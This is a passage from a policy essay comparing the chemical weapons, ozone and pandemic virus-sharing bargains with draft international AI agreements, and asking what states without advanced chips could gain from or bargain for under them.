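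On 6 August 1992, Australia's ambassador, Paul O'Sullivan, read out a statement on behalf of 22 members of the Group. The 22 promised to review their controls in light of how the Convention worked, "with the aim of removing such measures" for parties to the Convention that fully complied with it. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport de la Conférence du désarmement* (1992), O'Sullivan presented the statement as a way to ease concerns raised in the debates on Article XI. The Conference agreed on the draft treaty four weeks later, according to the International Enforcement Law Reporter's *Agreement to Ban Protection, Use & Stockpiling of Chemical Weapons Is Reached* (1992).

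The promise committed the exporters to very little. They agreed to hold a review and stated its aim, but they set no date and didn't say who would decide whether a country fully complied. In practice, each exporter could decide for itself.

Countries other than the Group's critics also made concessions that day. Canada and Britain accepted the draft despite complaining that it had weakened inspections. Chile accepted it too, although it thought Latin America had too few seats on the treaty's Executive Council. That was partly because the text, while applying the same ban to every member, reserved seats for countries with big chemical industries.

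### What happened to the promise

The Group's members soon made clear that they would keep it going. In November 1992 a British minister told Parliament that Britain would seek to maintain effective controls (Hansard 1992). The next month the members agreed that the Group had a continuing role, and by June 1993 it had admitted Argentina, Hungary and Iceland (Australia Group 1993). The 1993 editorial called the Group a stopgap that the treaty could eventually replace. It also warned that even states in full compliance would see the Group as discriminatory unless it admitted more non-Western members.

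In late 1994, the Australia Group (1994) reaffirmed the promise and defended the controls in the same statement. It argued that Article I forbids helping anyone make chemical weapons, so a government that doesn't check its exports risks breaking the treaty. Shortly before the Convention took effect on 29 April 1997, the Australia Group again called export controls essential.

The controls remain, and the members still say they don't harm honest trade. Shaw (2023), speaking for Australia at the OPCW, said they enable peaceful chemistry. Outsiders can't easily judge this because the Group keeps its members' export refusals confidential. IDSA (2008), an Indian defense institute, complained that all such groups were struggling to show they had overcome their secrecy.

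Relations improved in the early 2000s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments worried more about terrorists getting hold of these materials, and in 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to have export controls. Brockmann finds that most countries that have introduced controls since then use some version of the Group's lists. Many governments outside the Group therefore enforce rules it wrote.

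They haven't stopped complaining. In 2021, 2022 and 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted Chinese resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology, which many states saw as an attack on the export control groups. None of the Australia Group's members voted for them. Kazakhstan, which had formally committed in 2015 to following the Group's guidelines, voted for all three. Brockmann attributes the strong support to several grievances, including sanctions and individual licence decisions, so the votes reflect more than anger at the Group.

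### Who joined and who stayed out

By mid-2018 the Convention had 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were outside it. The table compares the records of some of the critics and holdouts on the Convention and on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

| | Joined the NPT | Joined the Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| India | Never | 1996 |
| Pakistan | Never | 1997 |
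| Cuba | 2002 | 1997 |
| Iran | 1970 | 1997 |
| Syria | 1969 | 2013 |
| Egypt | 1981 | Never |
| Israel | Never | Signed in 1993, never ratified |
| North Korea | 1985, announced withdrawal in 2003 | Never |

India, Pakistan, Cuba and Iran all ratified the convention within a few years of the promise, and none has left over the Group's failure to lift its controls. They accepted both a ban and inspections, neither of which any of the AI declarations required. India admitted to having chemical weapons and finished destroying them in 2009.

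The holdouts had other reasons for staying out. Egypt has linked its membership to Israel's refusal to join the NPT. Israel points to threats from its neighbors. South Korea and the United States believe North Korea has a large chemical arsenal. Syria joined in 2013 only after a sarin attack near Damascus, when the United States was threatening air strikes. Even then, it didn't give everything up. The Australia Group's 2026 statement cites a May 2026 OPCW report on a significant find of undeclared munitions and chemicals from the old regime's program.

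India went further and joined the Australia Group on 19 January 2018. The Australia Group (2018) welcomed India's effort to align its export controls with the Group's. The Wire reported that India's disarmament ambassador, Amandeep Singh Gill, said membership would help strengthen supply chains in biotechnology and chemicals. It also connected the move to India's campaign to enter the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By then India was a major chemical exporter with an interest in being a member. The Group had kept its controls, so India can't have been responding to their removal. But India hasn't sided completely with the Group, since it abstained on all three Chinese resolutions.

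### Why the critics joined

The 1992 promise probably did the least to win ratifications. It may have helped diplomats finish the text, since the timing fits. But by the time India, Pakistan, Cuba and Iran ratified, the Group had said repeatedly that its controls would continue. A government that wanted to join mainly because it expected the controls to end would have had good reason to wait.

Trade limits mattered more to countries with a chemical industry. The US Senate approved the treaty days before it took effect, after American chemical companies had warned that they would lose sales if the country didn't join. The limits can't have mattered much to a poor country that trades few of the listed chemicals, and Egypt, Israel and North Korea stayed out despite them. Most of the critics also joined more than two years before the ban on Schedule 2 trade began.

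The remaining explanations are the convention's equal obligations and the low military value of chemical weapons. India and Pakistan joined the Chemical Weapons Convention but refused the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose obligations are unequal, and Cuba joined the convention five years before it joined the nuclear treaty. Equal obligations may explain these choices, but so may the difference between the weapons. Gas depends on the weather and troops can protect themselves against it, so an army that gives it up loses much less than one that gives up nuclear weapons. Iraq had also attacked Iran with gas, which gave Iran a strong reason to want the ban.

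The 2017 nuclear ban treaty helps separate the two explanations. It applies the same prohibition to every state, yet no nuclear-armed state has joined, so equal terms evidently aren't enough to bring states in when the weapon is valuable.

It may still decide closer cases. Using invented numbers again in the inequality from the first section, suppose a state gets no reserved benefits from a treaty (*s* = 0), avoids penalties worth 2 and reduces risk by 1. Its reasons to join then total 3.

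| | *c*, what it gives up | *f*, political cost of unfairness | Total against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ban, weapon of little use | 1 | 1 | 2 | joins |
| Unequal ban, weapon of little use | 1 | 3 | 4 | refuses |
| Equal ban, valuable weapon | 8 | 0 | 8 | refuses |

Equality changes the result in the first two rows because the state has little else at stake, but it can't in the third. The first row still includes some penalty for unfairness because the exporters' club still exists. The critics' behavior suggests that this kind of resentment is real but fairly easy to live with.

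A similar dispute over biological weapons ended differently. Brockmann writes that the Group added biological goods to its controls in the early 1990s, and that these controls became a major point of contention in talks on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States, a leading power and not one of the states complaining about export controls, rejected the draft. It objected mainly that inspectors would miss cheaters and might expose its biodefense work and its companies' secrets.

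### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI chips closely resemble thiodiglycol in some ways. Both have mostly peaceful uses, a few countries control the supply, and buyers say the controls hold back their own development. The chemical case suggests that governments can make such complaints for decades and still join a safety treaty and even admit inspectors.

But the Group's lists cover a small part of the chemical trade. A country that can't get a licence for thiodiglycol can still build a large chemical industry, while a country that can't get advanced chips can't train advanced AI. Chips are also valuable for research and business as well as for weapons. Giving up the right to use them freely would therefore be a much greater sacrifice for a state with AI ambitions than giving up its chemical arsenal was for India, and the state would find it harder to tolerate controls it resented.

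There is also no equal ban on offer for AI. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States and Russia agreed to destroy the weapons that everyone else promised not to build. No AI agreement in force requires anything comparable of the leading developers, and the US rejects global governance of AI. Even a limit on training that applied to every country would leave the United States with most of the world's chips. Excluded states might accept that, as Chile accepted its seats, but the bargain would be less equal than the chemical one.

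A promise to lift chip controls for states that keep a safety agreement would also be harder to believe than the exporters' 1992 promise. The Australia Group's stated purpose is to stop weapons programs, so good inspections could in principle make its controls unnecessary. But the US uses chip controls against China partly to stay ahead, and inspections cannot remove that motive. A promise would be more believable for countries such as Malaysia, where Washington's stated worry is that chips will leak to China. It would need a date for lifting the controls and an outside judge of compliance, both of which the exporters left out in 1992. They could have asked the OPCW to judge compliance once it existed, but AI has no equivalent body.

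## Poorer states' demands in the ozone treaty and in influenza virus sharing

The Australia Group's critics joined the chemical weapons treaty although the exporters had promised them very little. China and India bargained harder over the ozone layer, staying out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol until richer countries agreed to pay for their compliance. Twenty years later, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu viruses to foreign laboratories because it expected no share of the vaccines made from them. In both disputes, poorer states withheld something that richer ones needed and got better terms, but most states without advanced AI chips have less to withhold.

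### Why China and India refused the 1987 terms

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. These gases drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten years before making cuts and increase its use up to that level in the meantime.

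Industrial countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of its CFCs (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). They used more than twenty times as much per person as the rest of the world. China and India wanted the countries that had caused the damage to pay the full cost of replacing the chemicals. India also feared depending on substitutes that only foreign companies could make.

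Their refusal mattered because their CFC use might grow, and outside the treaty it would have no limit. They used a small fraction of the world's CFCs but had over a third of its people, and by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India four. If China's 1.1 billion people had each used the permitted 0.3 kilograms, the country would have needed 330,000 tonnes a year, more than a third of what the world made in the early 1970s. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double the 1986 level of CFC production even if all four kept the treaty's rules.

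### What they won in London

The treaty's members met in London in June 1990, and China and India attended as non-members. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), told the meeting that current members accounted for over 90% of CFC production and use. But he thought the treaty would be meaningless unless it offered incentives to the newly industrializing countries outside it (UNEP, *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 1990).

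The members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 instead of halving their use, and created the Multilateral Fund, which industrial countries pay into. It started with $160 million for 1991–93, plus up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties." Histories of the treaty usually describe the extra money as reserved for China and India. The text mentions neither country, but at the meeting Margaret Thatcher pledged at least $9 million from Britain, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined, which fits that reading.

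The Multilateral Fund pays "incremental costs," meaning the extra cost of doing without the banned chemicals. If a refrigerator factory had to spend $1.5 million on new equipment and patent fees, and the new process then saved it $300,000, the Fund would pay the $1.2 million difference but not the cost of the factory itself.

Developing countries also gained a say in how the Fund spends its money, with seven of the fourteen seats on its executive committee. If the treaty's members can't reach consensus on the Fund, UNEP's *Decision II/8* requires a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the poorer countries and a majority of the richer ones. WAICO, by comparison, has so far given its members a vote but little money.

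The promise on technology was weaker. Members had to take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes on fair terms, but private companies owned many of the patents. A delegate from one developing country complained that rich governments wrote laws to stop the transfer of ozone-destroying technology, yet said they couldn't guarantee the transfer of harmless alternatives. The same problem would arise with chips, because it is much easier for a government to forbid a company to sell than to make it sell cheaply.

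Gallagher shows in a 1991 law journal article that the ten-year delay was already in the 1987 text, although writers often list it among the London concessions. Extra time was therefore not enough for China and India, which had refused to join even with the delay on offer.

Another London clause gets less attention but may be more useful to anyone drafting an AI agreement. Under it, developing members' capacity to meet their obligations depends on receiving the money and technology. A country that can't comply because the help fell short may notify the treaty's secretariat, and the other members may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case. Rich countries that fail to pay therefore put the poorer members' cuts at risk, whereas the exporters in the chemical dispute could break their promise without consequences for themselves.

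### Payment or penalties?

At the end of the meeting, India's delegate said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries and that the new text met many of their concerns. She and the Chinese delegate promised to recommend it to their governments. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

Joining the treaty also let poorer states avoid trade penalties. From January 1990, members had to ban imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from January 1993 they had to ban exports to them. Members were also drawing up a list of products containing CFCs that they would refuse to import from nonmembers. Brack, who studied the treaty's trade rules, notes that a country outside the treaty could escape the restrictions by proving that it kept to the treaty's limits. He also reports that negotiators later disagreed about the purpose of the restrictions. Some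 had wanted to win members, while others had mainly wanted to stop CFC factories from moving to countries outside the treaty.

Pfluger concludes that China and India joined mainly because of payment, while Gallagher calls the trade restrictions the treaty's main incentive. The timing supports Pfluger's view, because the restrictions were in the 1987 text and neither country joined until it had been promised money. But the restrictions took effect in stages, and India joined six months before the export ban, so the timing isn't conclusive.

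The evidence from inside China is better. Its refrigerator makers exported a lot and needed to give up CFCs to keep their foreign customers. Its foam makers sold mostly at home, so foreign trade bans barely affected them, and Pfluger reports that they switched because of money from the Fund. Trade penalties seem to have worked on the refrigerator makers, and payments on the foam makers.

Trade penalties and payments also reinforce each other. According to the economist Scott Barrett, as reported in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India joined because its possible export market was shrinking as other countries signed and because it had been promised payments. As a hypothetical example, suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 10 units, and losing all its trade in the affected goods would cost it 8. The threat of losing trade isn't enough to make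 it join. With a payment of 5, it joins once members account for more than five-eighths of that trade, because staying out then costs more than the remaining 5. When every other country is a member, a payment of just over 2 is enough. The penalties therefore reduce the payment needed, and reduce it further as membership grows.

More than twenty developing countries, including Kenya, Uganda and Malaysia, joined the treaty before the Fund existed, so not every poor country needed to be paid. Most had no CFC industry to give up, which fits the earlier prediction that states with little to lose sign readily. The pattern has exceptions, though. Mexico and Brazil had CFC industries and also joined early, and some of the roughly one hundred UN members still outside the treaty in June 1990 were poor countries that made no CFCs.

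### What the ozone bargain has cost

The Multilateral Fund lists budgets of $510 million for 1994–96, $540 million for 1997–99 and about $476 million for 2000–02. In 2023, governments agreed on a record budget of about $1 billion for three years, according to Refindustry's *MOP 35 decides to replenish of the Multilateral Fund*. These budgets can include money left over from earlier periods, so their sum would overstate what donors have paid. Total contributions since 1991 exceed $4 billion.

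The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the members settled on $695 million for 2027–29, of which only $360 million is new money. The treaty's experts had estimated that $1.23 to $1.69 billion was needed, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the package covers 41 to 57% of the need. Donors may feel less pressure now that developing countries have shut down their CFC production. The remaining work is mostly replacing later generations of cooling gases, some of which warm the climate.

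DeSombre (2000) worried in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that large developing countries might take the help and then refuse to finish phasing out ozone-depleting substances. That didn't happen on any large scale, and the treaty's 198 parties have now phased out 99.5% of these substances.

Rich governments tried to keep the bargain from becoming a precedent. One of the big contributors stated this aim in London, and the members wrote into the text that the Fund would not prejudice arrangements for other problems. Paying for AI would certainly cost more. At $30,000 a chip, the whole $695 million package would buy about 23,000 chips, perhaps enough for one country to train one leading model, but the Fund has to serve all developing countries for three years with that money.

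The penalties may also be hard to copy. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions in a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy. Cutting off a country's chips would be among the strongest trade restrictions possible. The ozone restrictions were probably easier to accept because they came with funding and exempted countries that kept to the limits.

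### Indonesia's refusal to share viruses

Since the 1950s, the World Health Organization (WHO) has run a network of laboratories that track influenza. Countries send them virus samples for free. The laboratories study the samples and pass suitable strains to companies, which make and sell vaccines. By early 2007, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country.

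Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples around the start of that year, after learning that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Nobody had asked Indonesia's permission, although WHO's guidelines said the laboratories should. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, complained that her country gave away its viruses and would then be unable to afford the vaccine. In a pandemic it might not get any, because rich countries had already ordered most of what the factories could make. She claimed that Indonesia owned the viruses found on its territory, just as a 1992 biodiversity treaty recognizes countries' rights over their plants and animals.

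Critics, many of them American, replied that Indonesia was putting everyone at risk, and Indonesians most of all. Their objection was reasonable, because laboratories need fresh samples to see whether a virus is becoming able to spread between people or resist drugs. That need also explains why Indonesia's refusal worked. Vietnam and Egypt had H5N1 too, but strains differ from place to place, so their samples could not fully replace Indonesia's.

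Indonesia shared only a few samples during the four years of negotiations. The 2009 swine flu pandemic began during the talks and bore out much of Supari's complaint. Rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine, and WHO's donated doses reached poorer countries mostly after the worst of the pandemic had passed.

### The 2011 framework

In May 2011, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It calls for countries to share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and for companies that use those viruses to provide benefits in return.

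A vaccine maker that wants the influenza viruses signs a contract with WHO and chooses at least two of six commitments. These include donating 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, reserving 10% for WHO at an affordable price, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. WHO may negotiate the percentages between 5 and 20. At 10%, a company that chose the donation and the reserved share and made 500 million doses would give WHO 50 million doses and reserve another 50 million for it at an affordable price.

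The other is money from companies that use the laboratory network. Together they pay $28 million a year, which WHO set as half the network's running costs. The money funds laboratories and pandemic preparations, mostly in developing countries. The companies pay every year, whereas no influenza pandemic has yet tested the quotas.

The quotas could fail during a pandemic because the contracts bind companies, not governments, and a government could still block exports from factories on its soil. The framework covers virus samples but does not clearly cover their genetic sequences. A company can now design some vaccines from a sequence posted online, so it needs the sample less than it did in 2007.

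Indonesia's demand was about fairness, and the country got a system that serves every poor country instead of a deal for itself alone. This outcome was fairly rare among the holdouts in the earlier cases. India's nuclear exemption, for example, benefited only India.

### The unfinished pathogen annex

The influenza framework did not apply to COVID-19, and rich countries again bought most of the early vaccines. According to WHO, governments adopted a broader treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. Under it, participating companies would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, medicines and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations.

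An annex is supposed to settle how this works, and countries can't sign the Agreement until they have adopted it. They missed the deadline and, on 22 May 2026, gave themselves another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). African countries and the European Union have each proposed a system with a network of laboratories and legally binding contracts. The proposals differ on where samples and sequences would be kept and when a company would start to owe anything.

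The hardest dispute is over the contracts. Governments could put complete standard contracts into the annex, or set minimum terms there and let WHO negotiate with each company later. By December 2025, more than 80 countries, mostly developing ones, had submitted their own drafts. Nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the September 2026 round brought up contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). They want to be able to enforce the 20% they have been promised. Governments haven't even settled whether the annex will cover influenza, which already has its own framework (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO*). The latest round ended on 13 November without a finished text, and the target is May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

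Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that companies' obligations should apply when a government approves a product for sale, because companies can't get around that step. He thinks developing countries are wrong to rely on controlling access to pathogens instead. Companies can often get a pathogen from somewhere else, and it may be impractical to prove which sample or sequence they used. Tying access to payment also slows down the science.

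### What states without AI chips hold

China, India and Indonesia had leverage because other countries needed something from them that was hard to get elsewhere. They could also withhold it for at least a few years without too much harm to themselves. The table applies the same tests to states without advanced AI chips.

| What they hold | Examples | Could the leading powers do without it? | Strength as leverage |
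|---|---|---|---|
| Data center sites | Malaysia, Gulf states | Yes for new sites; existing ones are costly to replace | Weak to moderate |
| Energy | Gulf states, Kyrgyzstan | Mostly, though quick access to power is valuable | Weak, moderate for the Gulf |
| Minerals | Congo's cobalt, China's rare earths | Congo's mostly, for chips; China's not for years | Weak, except for China |
| Chip testing and packaging | Malaysia | Yes, after some disruption | Moderate for a year or two |
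| Customers | India, Brazil, Indonesia | Yes, but companies would lose a lot of growth | Moderate, untested |
| Ability to host or supply evaders | Any state with chips or a busy port | No, if the agreement has to cover everyone | Potentially strong |

Sites and energy, the assets people mention most, usually give a country little leverage because so many countries offer them. If Malaysia held out for better treaty terms, developers could build in Thailand or Texas. In Lokshin's model, described earlier, electricity makes little difference to the cost of compute. The Gulf states are better placed because they can supply a lot of power and money quickly, while new American data centers may wait years for a grid connection. But the Gulf states depend on American chips to fill their data centers, so holding out would hurt them first.

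Withholding minerals has produced the clearest result so far. China, which was under US chip controls, tightened its own controls on rare earths in October 2025. A month later, Washington loosened its controls by suspending its subsidiaries rule in a trade deal. But China refines most of the world's rare earths, and no poor country has a comparable hold over any material that chipmakers need. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but a stoppage would hurt battery makers far more than chipmakers. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan hold the strongest positions in the chip supply chain, and they are rich and mostly aligned with the United States.

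Love writes about medicines, but his argument suggests a source of leverage that the AI debate has mostly overlooked, which is control over market access. India can't make advanced chips, but it can decide which AI products companies may sell to its 1.4 billion people. Before approving a model, it could require the developer to share safety test results or provide cheap computing time. Large countries could do this alone, but small ones would have to act as a group. Developers might stay away, and local businesses would then lose access to the best models. Open-weight models would also escape the rule.

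The ability to host evaders is the form of leverage most like what China and India had in 1990. CFC makers might have moved to countries outside the ozone treaty, and a developer that wants to avoid limits on training could likewise look for a country outside an AI agreement. Other countries cannot make up for a host that refuses to cooperate. For now this leverage is weaker than it was for CFCs, because China and India could make the chemicals themselves, whereas a host has to get its chips from a handful of suppliers. Washington can respond by restricting those supplies, as the November 2026 rule shows. If better algorithms made dangerous AI possible with a few thousand older chips, many more countries would have the kind of leverage India had with its four factories.

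Threatening to shelter a banned AI project is also difficult. In the ozone negotiations, India and China could truthfully say that they only wanted refrigerators and that rich countries had used the same chemicals for decades. A government that offers to shelter a banned AI project has no such excuse, and other countries would probably impose sanctions before they offered it a fund. A poorer state could more respectably ask for money to police its data centers and ports properly, since this policing is costly and mainly benefits other countries.

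Individually, most of these countries have less leverage than Indonesia had in 2007 and far less than China and India had in 1990. They would do better negotiating together. More than 80 countries have held a common position on pathogen contracts, although each could have sought a separate deal with the drug companies. No such group exists yet for chips. The four Southeast Asian governments in the November rule planned or opened their own talks with Washington, and each stands to gain if its neighbours' licences come later than its own.

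## What draft AI agreements offer states without advanced chips

States without advanced chips have little to bargain with on their own, so what they get from an AI agreement depends largely on what its drafters choose to offer. Two proposals for a binding agreement offer them mainly permission to buy chips. Many of these states already have that permission, and others couldn't afford to use it. A third proposal promises money, technology and lighter duties, but leaves most of the details open.

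### A treaty run by two countries

The strictest of the three is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that wants to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than humans. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need advance approval. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit. Anyone could keep using those with public weights, but the private ones would stay with the companies that made them, which are mostly American or Chinese.

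Under MIRI's draft agreement, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site, so three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. MIRI chose 16 because that many chips, running at half their top speed, would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Members would have 120 days to find every larger cluster, move it to a declared site and list its chips.

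A country with no such clusters would have little to do under these rules, though it would still need an agency to keep in touch with its AI researchers and punish forbidden work. The treaty also restricts research into making AI chips and designing better ones, which would matter greatly to a country that hopes to build its own chip industry.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would make nearly all the decisions. Their council acts only when both agree, and each can veto the treaty's technical body. Together they can amend the treaty without a vote of the other members, who may submit recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. MIRI compares the council to the governing board of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, but that board has 35 members. The council could add states with significant power or leverage over AI, so it would probably add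 the Netherlands before Kenya. Only council members pay for the organization, which is generous to the other states.

A member that leaves must give a year's notice and hand over or disable all its larger clusters. A state that never joined would get no new chips, but it might keep the ones it had if nobody suspected it of forbidden training. A government with many chips that had doubts about the treaty would therefore have a reason to delay joining.

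A state that doesn't join the treaty could still be attacked for a run above the treaty's limit. As a last resort, members may use sabotage or military force against anyone who seems to be building superintelligence, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The treaty defines any unauthorized run above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence.

### What members would get

MIRI thinks the United States and China together could attract nearly all other states, through their influence and through growing awareness of the danger. It mentions security and access to AI infrastructure as possible rewards for joining, and economic sanctions for states that need more persuading. The two powers would need the other states to join because, by MIRI's estimate, the next closest developer could catch up with them within a couple of years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*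 gives a similar case as its typical example of why a member might withdraw, in which a nonmember gets enough chips to catch up with the leaders. A single holdout with enough chips could therefore end the agreement, and it might be able to build quickly, since the fastest large data center so far took only about four months.

Yet none of the fifteen articles in MIRI's draft commits anyone to share chips, models or money. A separate outline of how the treaty might come about mentions pooled resources but not who would pay for them. The main reward for joining is that the technical body would normally approve chip sales to members and refuse sales to nonmembers. Members still aren't guaranteed chips, because the body must approve each shipment and either council member could apparently veto it. The council would also have to consent to each sale of chipmaking machines to members. Nonmembers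 could still rent monitored chips in member countries unless the council stopped this.

This reward just exempts states that can buy chips freely today from a penalty the treaty creates, and it is worth almost nothing to states too poor to buy them.

### Would India join?

India is a good test case because it has AI ambitions but no seat on the council. In the joining condition from the first section, its *s* would be small, since it can already buy American chips. Its *r* would be above zero, because India could be among the next countries to develop advanced AI. The cost *c* would be high because India would give up large training runs. Even for medium ones, it would have to show inspectors its code and data and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese official. The political cost *f* would also be high, as India's long-standing objection to the nuclear treaty suggests.

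That leaves *p*, the value of avoiding a chip embargo and sanctions. India would discount it by the chance that the two powers really impose them, so it joins if

chance of enforcement > (*c* + *f* − *s* − *r*) ÷ *p*

The numbers below are invented.

| | *s* | *r* | *c* | *f* | *p* | India joins if it thinks enforcement is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty as drafted | 1 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 89% |
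| With extra benefits worth 3 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 56% |
| With a council seat | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 67% |
| With both | 4 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 33% |

Under the treaty as drafted, India would join only if it were almost certain it would be punished for staying out. Its diplomats could reasonably doubt that, because the nuclear exporters made an exception for India in 2008 and American companies would lose a huge market in an embargo. With extra benefits or a council seat, India would join even if punishment seemed much less likely. The seat costs no money, but it would give a third country a veto over every council decision.

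### A chip treaty and a sliding scale of duties

Belfield's chip treaty requires less and doesn't cap training. A state would have to regulate its most advanced AI, have an international agency certify that it does so, and keep track of its advanced chips. The trade restrictions would apply to about one in every 400,000 of the world's chips and would be introduced gradually. Chips would first get identity numbers and a registry, then audits and built-in security features. Sellers would withhold them from states outside the scheme only in the last stage.

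The agency's second job, modeled on the IAEA's, would be to spread the benefits of AI by training people and helping with computing infrastructure. This job looks like a lower priority, because all five steps Belfield lists toward creating the agency concern testing, safeguards or monitoring.

Belfield expects critics to say the treaty divides states unfairly, as they say of the nuclear one, and thinks large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia might resent it. He responds that US export controls already affect the whole world and will probably continue, so a treaty would at least give states a way to get them loosened. This argument is convincing for Saudi Arabia, which already faces US restrictions on its chip purchases, but less so for a country that can buy freely. Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely start with US allies and without China, and members of the Chinese-led WAICO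 might then see it as an American club.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* is closer to what many developing countries have asked for. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference published it, and a Cambridge researcher was one of its two leads. It cites a UN count in which only seven of 193 member states had taken part in all seven main recent AI governance initiatives, while 118 had taken part in none. It objects that developing countries bear the costs of complying with rules they hardly influence.

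The paper proposes setting each state's duties according to its level of development, technical capacity and institutions. Developers in the leading countries would have to assess the risks of the most advanced models, and the people affected would have a right to supervise them. The UN climate convention and the World Trade Organization already require less of poorer members, and the ozone treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. The paper also recommends technology transfer, AI development funds, and bonds that cancel some of a country's debt if it meets agreed targets. But those targets would measure progress in building technical capacity rather than safety, so a government could earn debt relief by opening data centers that nobody inspects.

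Lighter duties would lower *c* for poorer states, but they could also attract developers who want to avoid the rules. Belfield calls a country that attracts them this way a "compute haven." One solution is to attach duties to hardware instead of national income, as MIRI's draft largely does. A country without big clusters would then have nothing to register, but the full rules would apply to any big cluster a developer built there. This addresses the complaint about burdens but not the one about influence, since a poor country would still have no vote.

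### Sharing chips, models or money

Clare, Manning and Dennis's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* sorts the possible benefits into resources for developing AI, access to finished AI systems, and a share of the proceeds. It summarizes a longer report for GovAI, an AI policy research group.

Resources include chips, cheap cloud computing, training courses, datasets and advice on how to train models. Several countries could share one big facility, as European physicists do at the CERN laboratory. This form is the most likely to please a government that wants its own AI industry, but it is expensive. At $30,000 a chip, the $3 billion fund that Guterres proposed would buy 100,000 H100s, or 1,000 for each of 100 countries, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. Clare and colleagues also worry that spreading resources could slow progress at the frontier,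 though that would hardly be a drawback under a treaty meant to slow it.

Access to AI systems costs less, because the models already exist and the companies gain customers. A company could charge lower prices in poorer countries, or the US government could lend foreign buyers the money for American systems. But people can get much of this access without their country joining an agreement. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and prices for advanced models are falling fast. Only benefits reserved for members count toward *s*, so members would need access to models much better than the free ones. Those better models are also likely to be the most useful for cyberattacks.

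Money is the most flexible benefit to share, since a government can spend it on power lines or schools if it needs those more than AI. Companies could promise to give away profits above a certain level, or rich countries could increase their aid as AI makes them richer. A proposed "AI Growth Bond" would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. But money alone wouldn't give a country a role in developing AI. A strict safety treaty might also leave less money to share, because companies that can't train better models may earn smaller profits. MIRI accepts that its draft agreement would impose costs on the industry.

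### How the offers could go wrong

| | Could the recipient misuse it? | Could the giver cut it off? | Would the giver deliver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the recipient's country | Yes, for forbidden training | Not the chips already there, unless they have a remote switch | Easy to check, because the chips arrive or they don't |
| Cloud computing abroad | Less easily, because the provider can monitor it | Yes, overnight | Depends on each year's budget |
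| Access to models | Yes, for cyberattacks or weapons research | Yes, except for open models already downloaded | Likely at first; prices could rise later |
| Share of future profits | Only by buying something dangerous with it | Yes, at the next payment | Doubtful |

Giving a state even 1,000 H100s carries risk, because on MIRI's assumptions about speed they could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days. Belfield describes two possible technical safeguards. Manufacturers could slow the connections between chips so that nobody can join them into a cluster big enough to train an advanced model, or they could build chips that stop working properly unless an outside authority keeps renewing a digital certificate.

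The certificate would prevent misuse very effectively, but it would make the fear of being cut off much worse. Whoever issues it could shut down a country's hospital software during a quarrel over tariffs. MIRI's draft similarly allows for chips that the council can disable remotely if it can't verify compliance. Slower connections seem a better compromise because they don't require anyone to have the power to shut chips off, although some governments would resent getting deliberately weakened chips.

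If there has to be a switch for shutting chips down, more countries could share control of it. Belfield discusses chips that start a large training run only after several parties approve, and engineers could perhaps make shutting chips down require the same approval. Developing countries hold half the seats on the ozone fund's committee, whereas MIRI's council would start with only the two leading powers. MIRI also mentions placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize it if its owner quit the treaty. This would give some states without chips leverage over the leading powers, but MIRI left the idea out of the draft.

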